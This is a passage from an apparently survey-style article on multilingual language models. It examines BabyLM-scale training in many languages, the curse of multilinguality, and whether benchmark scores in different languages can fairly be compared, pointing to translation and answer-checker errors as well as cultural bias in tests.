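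Tokenization also affects these scores. If the correct verb form has more tokens than the wrong one, the model is more likely to choose wrongly, and this may happen more often in some languages than in others. Testing agreement also favours Indo-European languages, where it is common. Chinese verbs don't agree with their subjects, so *BabyBabelLM* has to use a separate set of minimal pairs for Chinese. The team could only spot-check the pairs in some languages, and mistakes in the underlying annotations can end up in the test.

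Someone comparing two languages on MultiBLiMP would do best to compare one type of agreement at a time, with the number of pairs beside each score. Even then, the test covers only a small part of grammar. A Turkish model may get verb agreement right and still handle long chains of noun endings badly.

### The multilingual track of BabyLM 2026

The 2026 BabyLM Challenge uses both BabyBabelLM and the byte premium in its new multilingual track. The rules that Choshen and colleagues set out are as follows:

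- A team trains one model on English, Dutch and Chinese, with a budget equivalent to 100 million English words for all three together.
- The team may divide the budget among the languages as it likes.
- The model may process the equivalent of at most 1 billion words in total, counting repetitions, which usually means going through the text ten times.
- Teams also submit intermediate versions of the model, so that the organisers can see how quickly it learns.
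- Tests cover all three languages, some with fine-tuning and some without, and include hidden tasks that the organisers release shortly before the deadline.

The organisers chose Dutch because it resembles English and shares its script, and Chinese because it differs from English in both respects. Their baseline models divide the budget equally. At BabyBabelLM's figure of 539 MB per 100 million English words, an equal split is about 180 MB of English, 189 MB of Dutch and 178 MB of Chinese. The rules set limits in words, but megabytes are easier to apply here because Chinese is written without spaces between words.

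The languages share a model and a budget, so the model's Dutch may benefit from the English text, and a team can raise its Chinese score by giving Chinese a larger share. The track therefore tests how well a method uses a small multilingual mixture, and can't show whether the method would learn Dutch or Chinese equally well if trained on that language alone.

The same data would allow that experiment, because all three languages are in BabyBabelLM's first tier. A team could train one model per language, each on the equivalent of 100 million English words. The corpora would still differ in content, since 79% of the Chinese corpus is transcribed speech, compared with only 3% of the Dutch one. Cutting each corpus to the same mix of text types would help, but the Dutch transcripts amount to only 3.3 million tokens, so the matched corpora would be much smaller or contain very little speech.

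## What have separately trained models shown?

Researchers have trained thousands of small models, many of them on a single language. The results give little reason to think that current methods learn English better than other languages when the training text is comparable. They also show what a model gains and loses by learning several languages at once. But few of the models are large, and many of the comparisons are between models that differ in more than language.

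### Are some languages harder to predict?

Cotterell and colleagues used their parallel texts of parliamentary debates in 21 languages to train n-gram models and LSTMs, a kind of neural network that transformers have since largely replaced. The LSTMs read one character at a time. English and Danish were the easiest languages to predict, at 0.85 bits per English character, compared with 1.05 for Finnish and 1.09 for Hungarian.

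Languages with many grammatical endings tended to be harder to model. English has 6 inflectional categories in the database the team used, and Finnish has 198. Across the 21 languages, the number of categories had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the LSTMs' scores. The team then replaced every word with its dictionary form, so that "houses" became "house", and trained the models again. The correlation disappeared (-0.13, not statistically significant). The score for Finnish fell from 1.05 to 0.79 bits, while the score for English barely changed, from 0.85 to 0.83.

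Stripping endings also takes information out of the text, so this result may not mean that endings confuse the models. Some endings express information that is left out in English, and no model could fully predict those. Others are redundant, such as a plural marked on both the noun and the verb, and a good model should predict them almost perfectly. Only a failure on redundant endings would be a fault of the method, and Cotterell and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't separate the two cases. Their sample was also narrow, since 18 of the 21 languages were Indo-European. German doesn't fit the pattern, since it has only 38 categories but was almost as hard to predict as Finnish.

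A year later Mielke and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the first study, repeated it on a larger scale and couldn't reproduce the result. They added Bible translations in 62 languages, for a total of 69 languages from 13 families, and used better models. Morphological complexity no longer predicted difficulty, and neither did a wide range of other grammatical features. Two much simpler properties of the text predicted difficulty: the number of different words in it and, to a lesser extent, its length in characters.

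The old data still showed the earlier correlation, so the change must come from the wider sample, the new way of estimating difficulty or the better models. The team suspects that the models were crucial. The new result doesn't rule out an effect of word endings, because languages with many endings also tend to have more distinct words. The team also warns that studies of this kind can easily overgeneralise, because so few languages have suitable text.

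Some of the models used word pieces, which a program builds by repeatedly merging frequent sequences of characters. The best ratio of merges to distinct words in the text was 0.8 for English, 0.3 for Finnish and 0.2 for Estonian. A developer who chose this setting on English alone would choose badly for Finnish, although in this case tuning it hardly changed the comparison between languages.

Arnett and Bergen (2024), in *Why Do Language Models Perform Worse for Morphologically Complex Languages?*, shifted the explanation to the training data. They again found that models did worse in agglutinative languages such as Turkish, which string together endings with one meaning each, than in fusional languages, where one ending combines several meanings. They tested three possible causes:

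- Tokens may not line up with the meaningful parts of words. This did not explain the gap.
- Tokenizers may encode some languages less compactly than others. This explained part of it.
- Models may have less training text in agglutinative languages. The gap shrank most when the amounts were equal after correction for the byte premium.

Arnett and Bergen conclude that no language is harder to learn because of its type of morphology. *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* argues that each of the three tests is confounded because the models also differed in other ways. Researchers have suspected first endings, then vocabulary, and then the amount of content in the corpus, and the latest answer is still in dispute. None of the three studies found a difficulty that could be blamed with confidence on a method built for English.

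### The curse of multilinguality

When a single model is trained on many languages, they compete for its capacity. Conneau and colleagues named this the curse of multilinguality while developing XLM-R. If the model's size stays fixed, adding languages at first helps those with little text, because the model can apply what it learns from the others. Beyond some point, scores fall in all of them. In their experiments, average XNLI accuracy dropped from 71.8% to 67.7% as the number of pretraining languages rose from 7 to 100.

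The usual explanation is limited capacity. A model has to store everything it learns in a fixed number of parameters. Languages can share some of this, such as facts about the world, but the model also has to store each language's own words, endings and word order. Adding languages therefore leaves less room for what is particular to each one. On this account, a bigger model can take on more languages before its scores fall.

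Mueller and colleagues (2020) directly compared monolingual and multilingual models in *Cross-Linguistic Syntactic Evaluation of Word Prediction Models*. Their CLAMS test uses minimal pairs for subject-verb agreement in English, French, German, Russian and Hebrew. LSTMs trained on one language generally did better than an LSTM trained on all five. On several constructions, accuracy was higher in the languages with richer morphology. Endings that make text harder to predict may make agreement easier to learn, perhaps because it is marked more often in the text. *Right Tool, Right Job* cites later work by one of its authors that found the same tendency, with models of morphologically rich languages reaching grammatical competence from far less text than models of English.

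*When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* (Chang, Arnett and colleagues, 2023) examines when adding languages helps, using over 10,000 models trained in about 250 languages. For a language with little text, adding a moderate amount of text in other languages helped as much as enlarging its own corpus by up to 33%, mainly when the added languages had similar syntax. Models always did worse in languages with plenty of text when other languages were added. As more text was added, results for low-resource languages also began to worsen, which the team attributes to limited model capacity. Their largest models had only 45 million parameters, so they reached this limit early.

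Mostly the same team then released monolingual models for 350 languages, described in *Goldfish* (2024). The models have at most 125 million parameters, but they predicted text better than multilingual models more than ten times their size in 98 of the 204 languages in the FLORES translation set. The large multilingual models did better on reasoning tests. This suggests that for a language with little text, a small dedicated model can be better at recognizing normal sentences, while reasoning seems to benefit more from size and from text in other languages.

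In many such comparisons, the total amount of training text is fixed, so each added language leaves less text for the others. Scores could then fall even in a model with unlimited capacity. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of adding languages from the effect of having less text in each, using models with 1.1 and 3 billion parameters.

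They began with 30 languages and a fixed total of 100 billion tokens. Loss in the non-English languages stayed fairly stable until English made up about 40% of the text, and then rose. When they instead kept 90 billion tokens of the other languages and added English on top, English could reach 60% of the mixture without harming them. The harm therefore comes mostly from reducing the other languages' own text. The trade-off also appears at BabyLM's scale. In experiments by Hwang and colleagues, raising English from a third to 70% of a fixed budget lowered Dutch scores by 1.2 points on tests without fine-tuning.

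Foroutan and colleagues then raised the number of languages from 25 to 400, keeping English at 40% of the 100 billion tokens. They tried dividing the rest in proportion to the amount of text each language has on the web. They also tried boosting small languages by raising each language's share to a power of about 0.3, as in XLM-R.

| Languages in the mixture | English loss, natural amounts | English loss, small languages boosted |
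|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.678 | 2.675 |
| 100 | 2.682 | 2.687 |
| 400 | 2.678 | 2.707 |

With natural amounts of text, the models did no worse in English or the other large languages. With boosting, the loss in the other languages rose by up to 0.1. The team concludes that the number of languages is not itself the problem. They blame finite capacity, which would also limit a single-language model, and the noisy text that boosting repeats.

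The stable column is not very surprising, because the languages ranked between 200th and 400th have very little text, and adding them in proportion to that text barely changes the training data. The result doesn't show that a model of this size could learn 400 languages well. The only monolingual models available for comparison were trained on English.

The same study qualifies the finding that similar languages help most. For a group of Slavic languages, adding English to the training text helped as much as adding Russian, as long as the added language made up no more than half the text. At about 60% and above, when the smaller languages had little text of their own, Russian helped slightly more. A mixture of English and Russian worked best.

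*ATLAS* (Longpre et al., 2025) analyzed 774 training runs with models of up to 8 billion parameters. It estimates that doubling the number of languages without losing quality requires a model 1.18 times as large and 1.66 times as much text in total. Each language would then have 83% of the text it had before, and transfer from the other languages would make up for the missing text. This supports the view that the curse of multilinguality is a limit of capacity that developers can overcome with larger models and more text, at least for languages that have enough text to add.

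### BabyBabelLM's models

BabyBabelLM's developers trained a small model for each of their 45 languages. Jumelet and colleagues used one recipe throughout, a GPT-2 network (an early OpenAI design that predicts the next token) with four layers, 17.1 million parameters and a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. Each model went through its corpus ten times. The nine languages with the equivalent of 100 million English words gave these results:

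| Test | What it measures | Chance | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBLiMP (seven languages) | Grammatical agreement | 50% | 71.3–94.1% |
| SIB-200 | Recognising the topic of a sentence | 14.3% | 63.7–82.6% |
| Belebele | Reading comprehension | 25% | 23.3–30.0% |
| ARC | School science questions | 25% | 25.3–28.8% |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a plausible continuation | 25% | 25.9–27.3% |

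SIB-200, Belebele and ARC involved fine-tuning, and the other two tests didn't. The models learned a good deal of grammar and could learn to sort sentences by topic, but had almost no usable knowledge or reasoning. When the models for every language score near chance on a test, the results can't show whether the method favours one language.

On MultiBLiMP, the English model scored 82.0%, below the models for French (94.1%), Bulgarian (90.8%), Dutch (90.5%), German and Ukrainian (both 88.6%). Only the Persian model, which was trained almost entirely on school materials, scored lower, at 71.3%. A recipe strongly biased towards English should not produce this order. This is only weak evidence against such a bias, because each language has its own sentence pairs and the English ones may be harder.

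Jumelet and colleagues find that scores depend strongly on the amount of training text. With the equivalent of a million words, the Russian model scored 58.5% and the Turkish model 64.9%. But the Basque model scored 94.5% with 10 million words, higher than any language's model with 100 million, so the sentence pairs used in the test must matter a lot too.

The team also trained one joint model on all 45 languages. The monolingual models generally beat it on MultiBLiMP, but the joint model did slightly better in four languages of the smallest tier. This resembles the curse of multilinguality, and the joint model's vocabulary seems crowded. Its 32,768 tokens work out at about 730 per language if none are shared, although the model has 111 million parameters, over six times as many as a monolingual one.

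However, the joint model made only one pass through the text, while the monolingual models made ten. The monolingual French model processed about a billion tokens of French, counting repetitions, and the joint model about 100 million. This difference could explain the monolingual models' lead without any competition between languages. It also makes the four exceptions more striking, because the joint model did better there with a tenth of the exposure. A fair test would give both kinds of model the same number of passes.

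Models trained on English and one other language come closer to that. They saw the full corpus of each language five times, while the monolingual models saw theirs ten times, yet the two groups scored about the same on MultiBLiMP. Adding English raised scores in most languages on several tests of knowledge and topic classification. Dutch scores rose by 24.8 points on SIB-200 but fell slightly on a set of exam questions, possibly because the Dutch corpus contains school exams and the English text diluted them.

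### Does a second language get in the way?

The bilingual models in the BabyBabelLM experiments were trained on different kinds of text in each language. Zeng, Feng and Frank (2026) removed most of that difference in *Bringing Up a Bilingual BabyLM*. They had commercial language models write 100 million words of English dialogue between parents and children, then translate it into Spanish, Chinese and Dutch. They trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on 50 million words of English, either alone or with an equal share of dialogues in a second language. They ran each condition three times.

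Adding a second language did not measurably harm the models' English. On tests of English grammar and word similarity, the bilingual models scored within the normal variation of the English-only models. In the second language, they did nearly as well as models trained on twice as much text in that language. It made little difference whether each parent kept to one language or both switched between the two. The pattern was the same for smaller models, with 39 or 16 million parameters. Cutting the text to 20 million words lowered all the scores but did not create a gap between the bilingual and single-language models.

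In a control experiment, shuffling the words of the Spanish text into random order left English scores unchanged. Even random characters did little damage as long as the tokenizer stayed the same. So the lack of harm to English doesn't depend on anything it has in common with Spanish. The models apparently had enough capacity to learn 50 million words of English whatever else they were trained on, as one would expect if the curse of multilinguality is a matter of capacity. Two languages and 100 million words are too little to test the limits of that capacity.

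To check whether the result depended on artificial dialogues, Zeng and colleagues repeated the experiment with 29 million words of real conversations with children and a machine translation of them into Spanish. English-only models passed 72.1% of the English minimal pairs and bilingual models passed 73.3%, a difference within the margin of error. The Spanish grammar scores are less reliable. Models that had seen no Spanish passed 61.4% of the Spanish pairs, because sentence length often indicates the right answer.

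In *Learning from Child-directed Speech in Two-language Scenarios*, Binyamin and Sulem (2026) kept the total amount of text fixed, so a bilingual model saw only half as much of each language as a monolingual one. Their English and French corpora match in size and type, with 2.5 million words of child-directed speech, 2.5 million words of Wikipedia, or about 10 million words of mixed text in the same proportions. They trained two main encoders, RoBERTa and its smaller variant BabyBERTa, and fine-tuned them in the language of the test.

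Their most prominent result is that bilingual pretraining greatly improves French inference. The scores on the French part of XNLI, for models pretrained on 2.5 million words of Wikipedia, suggest a different reading:

| Pretraining text | BabyBERTa | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| French only | 37.9 | 65.5 |
| Half French, half English | 61.7 | 66.1 |
| English only | 33.0 | 64.4 |

Only BabyBERTa gained 24 points; RoBERTa gained 0.6. BabyBERTa had scored close to chance (33) when pretrained on French text, so it had hardly learned the task. RoBERTa did nearly as well when it had seen only English before fine-tuning, so most of its score must come from the French examples used in fine-tuning. At this scale, XNLI is a poor measure of what a model learned in pretraining. With 10 million words of Wikipedia, the bilingual advantage in French disappeared for both models.

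Binyamin and Sulem also write that English consistently outperforms French, even with matched data. Their tables support this only for question answering, where the French tests are machine translations of the English ones. On CLAMS, the agreement test, the French monolingual models scored higher than the English ones in all eight comparisons, and on inference they did so in three of eight. Matching the corpora removed one possible explanation for the gap in question answering, but the machine translation of the French tests could still contribute to it.

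### Are current methods tuned to English?

To find out whether a method favours English, it helps to compare two methods within each language. Suppose methods $A$ and $B$ learn from the same corpus in each language $\ell$ and take the same test, with scores $s_\ell(A)$ and $s_\ell(B)$. The quantity of interest is

$$\Delta_\ell = \big[s_{en}(A)-s_{en}(B)\big]-\big[s_\ell(A)-s_\ell(B)\big].$$

If $A$ suits English in particular, its lead over $B$ should be larger in English, and $\Delta_\ell$ should be positive. An unusually hard Turkish test lowers both models' Turkish scores, so it distorts $\Delta_\ell$ much less than it distorts a plain gap between English and Turkish scores. The clearest sign that $A$ suits English in particular would be if it beat $B$ in English but lost to it in Turkish.

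Few studies allow this calculation. The closest result to a reversal comes from GPT-BERT, a design that won the English BabyLM Challenge in 2024. When Jumelet and colleagues trained it on their multilingual collection, it did not outperform plain GPT-2. Its advantages may be specific to English, or they may equally depend on the model size, settings or tests used in the English challenge. Telling these explanations apart would require a comparison that keeps all three the same in English and the other languages.

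*The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (Song, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 contest that instead invited methods made for Chinese. Eighteen teams trained models on at most 102 million Chinese words. The winning model was also trained to predict pinyin (a character's pronunciation written in Latin letters), and its corpus included 6.8 million words of added facts, many of them about characters. It scored 91.6 on knowledge of Chinese characters, compared with about 52 for simple baseline models and 50 for guessing.

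On general language understanding, the same model scored 60.0, slightly below the best entry's 61.0. The final ranking averages three groups of tests: language understanding, knowledge of characters, and how well a model's internal vectors predict brain activity. Without the character tests, the winner would have come fourth. Its method is the kind Bender recommends, built on knowledge of a particular language. The method worked very well for what it was designed to teach but brought no clear advantage elsewhere, so the contest doesn't show that ordinary methods were limiting models' performance in Chinese.

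*Qwenfant* (Edman and Fraser, 2026), which led BabyLM's multilingual track when it was submitted, also departed from the usual approach. It used a larger model that reads single characters, and had a language model summarise the English training data and translate it into Dutch and Chinese. Together these changes added 11 points to the baseline's score. Reading characters avoids a tokenizer that may suit one language better than another, but the gain also reflects the new text and the larger model.

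The French-only model in *Right Tool, Right Job* shows how easily a comparison between languages can go wrong. It is a GPT-2 network with 125 million parameters, trained on 92 million words, mostly from Wikipedia. It passed 86.0% of 1,761 minimal pairs based on a grammar guide for Quebec French, with only small differences between five training runs. A standard design can therefore learn a lot of French grammar from about as many words as a human learns from, although this model scored at chance on a test of world knowledge.

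The paper compares the 86.0% with the best scores then posted in English (80.8%), Dutch (81.7%) and Chinese (78.6%). It argues from its results on the wider BabyLM tests that the choice of language matters more than the choice of architecture, but neither those results nor the grammar scores support this. The four grammar scores come from four different tests, the Dutch and Chinese models were trained on only about 50 million words of those languages, and the wider BabyLM tests had to be translated for the French model. The score on one set of translated items was 34%, well below chance, which the paper attributes to artefacts of the test.

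Small models can answer only part of the question. They need little enough compute to be trained repeatedly in many languages, and they learn enough grammar for differences to show. They can reveal that a design fails to learn agreement in some language from 100 million words, but no such failure found so far clearly results from tuning on English. They can't yet reveal comparable failures in knowledge and reasoning. Jumelet and colleagues cite evidence that the mechanisms that let a model learn from examples in a prompt appear only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, far more than these corpora contain. The supply of tests is also limited, since MultiBLiMP covers only seven of the nine languages for which BabyBabelLM has the equivalent of 100 million words.

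## Can scores in two languages be compared?

Scores in two languages can be compared directly only if the tests are equally hard. Otherwise, a model that scores 90% on an English test and 70% on a Swahili one may not be worse at Swahili. A translated test, such as XNLI, has the same questions in every language, but translation can change a question's meaning or make the wording unnatural, and the content still comes from the source culture. A native test, written in the language itself, avoids these problems, but the Swahili questions may be harder than the English ones, in which case the 70% might even reflect more skill than the 90%.

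### The French gap in mathematics

Mathematics ought to be the easiest subject to translate, because the calculation is the same in every language and the answer is a number. MGSM, a common test of multilingual reasoning, has 250 school problems, translated from English into ten languages by professionals. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, gave it to 11 models, all of which scored at least 94% in English. But GPT-5's score fell from 97.6% in English to 80.0% in French, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 97.6% to 82.4%. In Swahili, GPT-5's score fell by only 2.4 points. Models are trained on far more French than Swahili, so the larger drop in French was odd, and the team examined the test more closely.

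Some translations had changed the problem. One English problem asks how many girls are not in the girl scouts, but the German version asks how many are. In another, an orange costs "5 less" than a watermelon in English but "5 times less" in German. A third German translation moves a walk from Tuesday to Thursday, though most models inferred the intended meaning. The English originals also had faults, and the team reworded 22 of the English problems.

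The program that checked the answers also caused errors. It deletes commas and treats a full stop as a decimal point, which suits English. A French answer of "2.000", meaning two thousand, becomes 2, and "12,00", meaning twelve, becomes 1200. It also fails to convert Bengali numerals, which the Gemma models often used.

Peter and colleagues wrote a more tolerant checker. They also had Gemini 2.5 Pro retranslate any problem that most of the strong models got wrong. The table gives the gap between each model's English score and its score in another language, in points:

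| Model and language | Original test | New checker | New checker and corrected problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, French | 17.6 | 7.6 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, French | 15.2 | 6.4 | 0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, French | 10.4 | 7.6 | -0.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B, Bengali | 53.2 | 12.0 | 8.8 |
| GPT OSS 20B, Swahili | 22.0 | 21.2 | 18.4 |

GPT-5's remaining gap in French amounts to three problems. After both corrections, the difference between a model's best and worst language was 1.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.6 for GPT-5 and 2.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. None of the three scored highest in English.

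The method of correction exaggerates how completely the gap closed. The team revised problems because strong models failed them, then checked that models could solve the new versions, which partly explains the scores near 100%. A gap also can't show up on a test that a model passes almost perfectly in every language, and Peter and colleagues note that harder tests might show one. Still, the mistranslations and checking faults were real, and the original French scores were not evidence that these models reason badly in French. But GPT OSS 20B's gap in Swahili hardly changed, so it probably reflects a real weakness.

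Smaller errors are common in machine-translated tests. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) studied three English tests that a commercial system had translated into official EU languages. In one Slovenian item, feet had become metres, which ruined the calculation. The team tested eight models and took into account whether each could solve the English original. The chance of a correct answer was 6 to 8 percentage points lower when the translation contained at least one error. They used GPT-5.2 to find errors, and it marked at least one error in 63% of the translated items. The estimate based on these markings is 6.8 points per faulty item, so the overall loss is about $0.63 \times 6.8 \approx 4.3$ points. This figure is rough because GPT-5.2 agreed only moderately with professional translators about where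 the errors were. But it means that a model could score 4 points lower on a translated test without being any worse at the language.

### Machine translation as a substitute

Professional translation is expensive, so Hu and colleagues checked whether their machine-translated versions of XNLI and XQuAD gave the same scores as the professional ones. mBERT scored 3.0 F1 points lower on the machine-translated XQuAD than on the professional version, but its accuracy was 2.4 points higher on the machine-translated XNLI.

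Errors of two or three points are averages over languages, and the error in a single language can be larger. In Hu and colleagues' detailed results, mBERT's XNLI score was higher on machine translations than on professional ones by 7.3 points in Urdu and 0.5 in Swahili, but lower by 0.9 in Turkish. As a result, mBERT scored 3.7 points higher in Turkish than in Urdu on the professional translations, but 4.5 points lower on the machine translations.

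Machine translation can also change which of two models looks better. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned a second copy of mBERT on machine translations of the English training data. On the Thai version of XQuAD, its F1 was 36.9 with the professional translation and 79.5 with the machine translation. The ordinary mBERT scored 42.7 and 41.1, which put it 6 points ahead on the professional translation and 38 behind on the machine translation. Hu and colleagues think that a model trained on machine translations learns to exploit their peculiarities, and they advise against testing such models on machine-translated data. Thai is an extreme case; averaged over ten languages, machine translation overstated the second model's score by 4.0 points.

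*Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) found something similar in prompted models. Models generally did better on human translations in French, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better on machine translations in Yoruba. The paper suggests this is probably because much of the Yoruba they learned from was itself machine-translated. If so, a machine-translated test rewards a kind of Yoruba that its speakers don't write. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), a case study of Icelandic, adds that developers who tune models to unadapted translations may teach them unnatural constructions. The risk is greater in small languages, which have little other text to counteract the benchmark's influence.

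### Questions from another culture

Even a flawless translation of a test keeps the content of the original. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law, and developers often use translations of it to test models in other languages. Singh and colleagues had 200 annotators examine 2,850 of the English questions, 50 from each subject. The annotators judged that 28% require knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Of the questions that require regional knowledge, 84.9% concern North America or Europe. The questions in one subject are about right and wrong according to "moral standards in the US", and translating them into Swahili does not change that.

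A model that does well on Swahili questions about the United States can recall American facts in Swahili. This is a real skill, but it doesn't establish that the model knows much about Kenya or Tanzania.

Singh and colleagues then ranked 14 models in each language on the full sample, on the 792 culturally sensitive questions and on the 2,058 neutral ones. Compared with the full-sample rankings, those on the neutral questions had an average of 3.4 changes, totalling 3.7 positions, and those on the sensitive questions had an average of 5.7 changes, totalling 7.3 positions.

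Part of this difference would be expected whatever the questions were about. The neutral questions make up 72% of the full sample, so the ranking based on them can hardly differ much from the full ranking, while the ranking based on the 792 sensitive questions is more subject to chance. The subjects also differ, with 56% of the sensitive questions coming from the humanities and 45% of the neutral ones from science, technology and mathematics. A model that is good at history would rank higher on the sensitive questions even if culture played no part. In a smaller version of the test with 200 questions of each kind per language, rankings on the sensitive questions still varied more, which suggests that the number of questions is not the whole explanation. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing the two scores separately.

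### Three sets of proverbs

*ADAGE* (Haj Ahmed and Grissom, 2026) is a set of native tests in three languages, built from local proverbs. A model reads a short everyday scenario and chooses which of four proverbs fits it. In one Japanese item, a teacher checks exam papers twice before handing them out, and the answer is "Tap the stone bridge before crossing". The best of 14 open models scored 41.3% in Amharic, 70.1% in Arabic and 93.0% in Japanese. Haj Ahmed and Grissom conclude that the differences reflect real gaps in what models can do in each language.

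The tests differ too much for their scores to be compared across languages. The Arabic items draw on 822 proverbs from several dialects, while the Japanese items draw on only 69, some of which have close English or Chinese equivalents, such as "one stone, two birds". A language model wrote the scenarios in all three languages, and the automatic judges flagged 37.6% of the Amharic test items for possible quality problems but none of the Japanese ones. The three scores also come from different models, since Gemma 3 27B did best in Amharic and Arabic but Aya Expanse 32B did best in Japanese, where Gemma scored 86.0%.

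The paper also reports that models do worse on all three native tests than on an existing English proverb test. But in its results table, nine of the 14 models score higher in Japanese than in English. Aya Expanse 32B, for example, scores 93.0% in Japanese and 77.5% in English. This is weak evidence that it understands Japanese proverbs better than English ones, since the English test has five options instead of four and its stories come from crowd workers. The same doubts apply when a model scores lower in Arabic than in English. Hu and colleagues similarly caution that high Finnish and Indonesian scores on TyDiQA-GoldP, also a native test, may be due to simpler Wikipedia passages.

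The pattern of wrong answers still gives the Amharic result some meaning. Each item includes one wrong proverb chosen at random and two that are closer to the right answer. In Arabic, the models chose the random proverb less often than either of the other wrong ones. In Amharic, their errors were spread almost evenly, as if they couldn't read the scenario well enough to rule out an unrelated proverb. But badly written scenarios could produce the same pattern. Leaving out the flagged items changed the top models' scores by at most 1.3 points, but the items were flagged by language models that struggled with Amharic themselves. Giving the items to native speakers would be a better check.

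### How exact is a score on 100 questions?

The Japanese test has just 100 items, and a different hundred would have given a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a test as a random sample from all the questions that its makers could have written. For $n$ independent questions and a share $p$ of correct answers, the standard error and the 95% confidence interval are

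$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}, \qquad p \pm 1.96 \times SE.$$

For the Japanese score, $SE = \sqrt{0.93 \times 0.07/100} \approx 0.026$, so the interval is 93 ± 5 points. Scores nearer 50% have wider intervals. For example, a model that gets 70 of 100 questions right has an interval of 61% to 79%.

| Test | Items | Best score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 716 | 41.3% | 37.7–44.9% |
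| Arabic | 1,222 | 70.1% | 67.5–72.7% |
| Japanese | 100 | 93.0% | 88.0–98.0% |

These intervals are far apart, so chance in the sampling of questions doesn't explain the differences between the three scores. But the intervals account only for that chance. If the Japanese questions are easier, adding a thousand more like them would narrow the interval without making the comparison fairer.

The Japanese interval is also too narrow, because the items are not independent. Haj Ahmed and Grissom put 15% of the 69 proverbs, or about ten, in each test set, with about ten scenarios per proverb. A model that doesn't know a proverb may fail all its scenarios. If models always passed or failed all of a proverb's scenarios together, the test would have only about ten independent observations, and the margin would be about 16 points instead of 5. The true margin is somewhere between the two. The 93.0%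 is also the highest of 14 scores, and the top score on a small test is usually due partly to luck.

Miller gives a formula for the standard error when questions come in related groups, which includes the correlations within each group. It matters for multilingual tests because the same problem in ten languages isn't ten independent problems. For an Anthropic model's average score on MGSM, the standard error was 1.62 points with this correction and 0.86 without it.

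### Two models in one language

The difficulty of a test matters much less when two models take the same one. As a simple approximation, let the score of model $m$ in language $\ell$ be

$$s_{m,\ell} = a_{m,\ell} - d_\ell + e_{m,\ell},$$

where $a$ is the model's ability in that language, $d$ the difficulty of the test, including any translation errors, and $e$ the sampling error. Leaving sampling error aside, the difference between models $A$ and $B$ in Swahili and the difference between English and Swahili for model $A$ are

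$$s_{A,sw}-s_{B,sw} = a_{A,sw}-a_{B,sw},$$

$$s_{A,en}-s_{A,sw} = (a_{A,en}-a_{A,sw}) + (d_{sw}-d_{en}).$$

To say that model $A$ is better than model $B$ in Swahili, we only need to assume that the Swahili test is about equally hard for both, because its difficulty then cancels out of the comparison. But to say that $A$ is worse in Swahili than in English, we need to know how much harder the Swahili test is than the English one, and usually nobody does.

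The measured gap between languages can therefore change greatly from one test to another, so no single test establishes a model's overall gap. In *Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Raji and Venkatasubramanian, 2025), Qwen3-8B's best and worst scores among English, French and Spanish differed by 3.0 points on a reading test, 14.4 on MGSM and 31 on a test of following instructions. All three tests are translated, and all three languages have plenty of data.

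Comparing two models on the same questions also reduces sampling error, because both tend to miss the same questions. On the Japanese proverbs, Aya Expanse 32B leads Gemma 3 27B by 7 points. If the items were independent and each model had been tested on a different set of 100, the margin of error on that lead would be 8.4 points, which would leave the ranking in doubt. On a shared set, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' answers (Miller's illustrative value), the margin falls to 6.1 points. Because the items come from so few proverbs, they are not independent, and the lead is less certain than a margin of 6.1 points would make it.

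In the study of EU languages, Thellmann and colleagues estimated how the language models would rank if the translations had no errors, and the ranking barely changed. This is weaker evidence than it seems that translation errors don't affect rankings, because they assumed that the language models differ in their starting level but that an error affects them all equally. Under that assumption, their analysis could hardly have produced a different order.

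A later study by much the same team is a better test. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Gold vs. Translation*, ran 29 models on translations of MMLU and on native tests in five Nordic and Baltic languages. They used Kendall's tau to measure how well the two rankings of the models agree. Tau is 1 if the tests put every pair of models in the same order and 0 if they agree no more than expected by chance.

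| Native test | Agreement with translated MMLU |
|---|---|
| Swedish university entrance and professional exams | 0.89 |
| Estonian school exams | 0.88 |
| Norwegian quiz questions | 0.85 |
| Danish citizenship tests | 0.82 |
| Facts about Sweden | 0.51 |

Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.89 means the two tests rank about 94% of pairs of models in the same order, and 0.51 means about 75%. The models range from under 2 billion parameters to over 70 billion, and large ones do better on nearly everything, so some agreement is inevitable. The team therefore checked whether the translated score helps to predict the native one once a model's size and its reading score in the language are known. It clearly did for the Swedish exams but not measurably for the facts about Sweden. The test of Swedish facts is also the only one without multiple-choice answers, which may partly explain the difference. Translated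 MMLU is a fair guide for choosing a model to answer school or professional questions in Swedish, but not questions about Swedish people and events.

Comparisons within a language can also fail when a fault in the test affects one model more than another. On the original French version of MGSM, DeepSeek V3 led GPT-5 by 11.2 points. The lead shrank to 1.2 points with the better answer checker, because the original checker had rejected far more of GPT-5's correct answers over French number formats, and to 0.4 with the corrected problems as well. The two Thai tests are another example, since only one of the two models had learned from machine translations. Faults like these are easier to find than a difference in difficulty between languages, because a tester can read the answers the checker rejected and try a second translation.

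## What does an average across languages hide?

An average across languages can mislead in three ways, even if every score in it is accurate. Closely related languages count as though each were independent evidence, gains in one language cancel losses in another, and languages without a test don't count. XTREME doesn't give every tested language the same weight, but doing so would solve none of these problems.

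### Related languages as independent evidence

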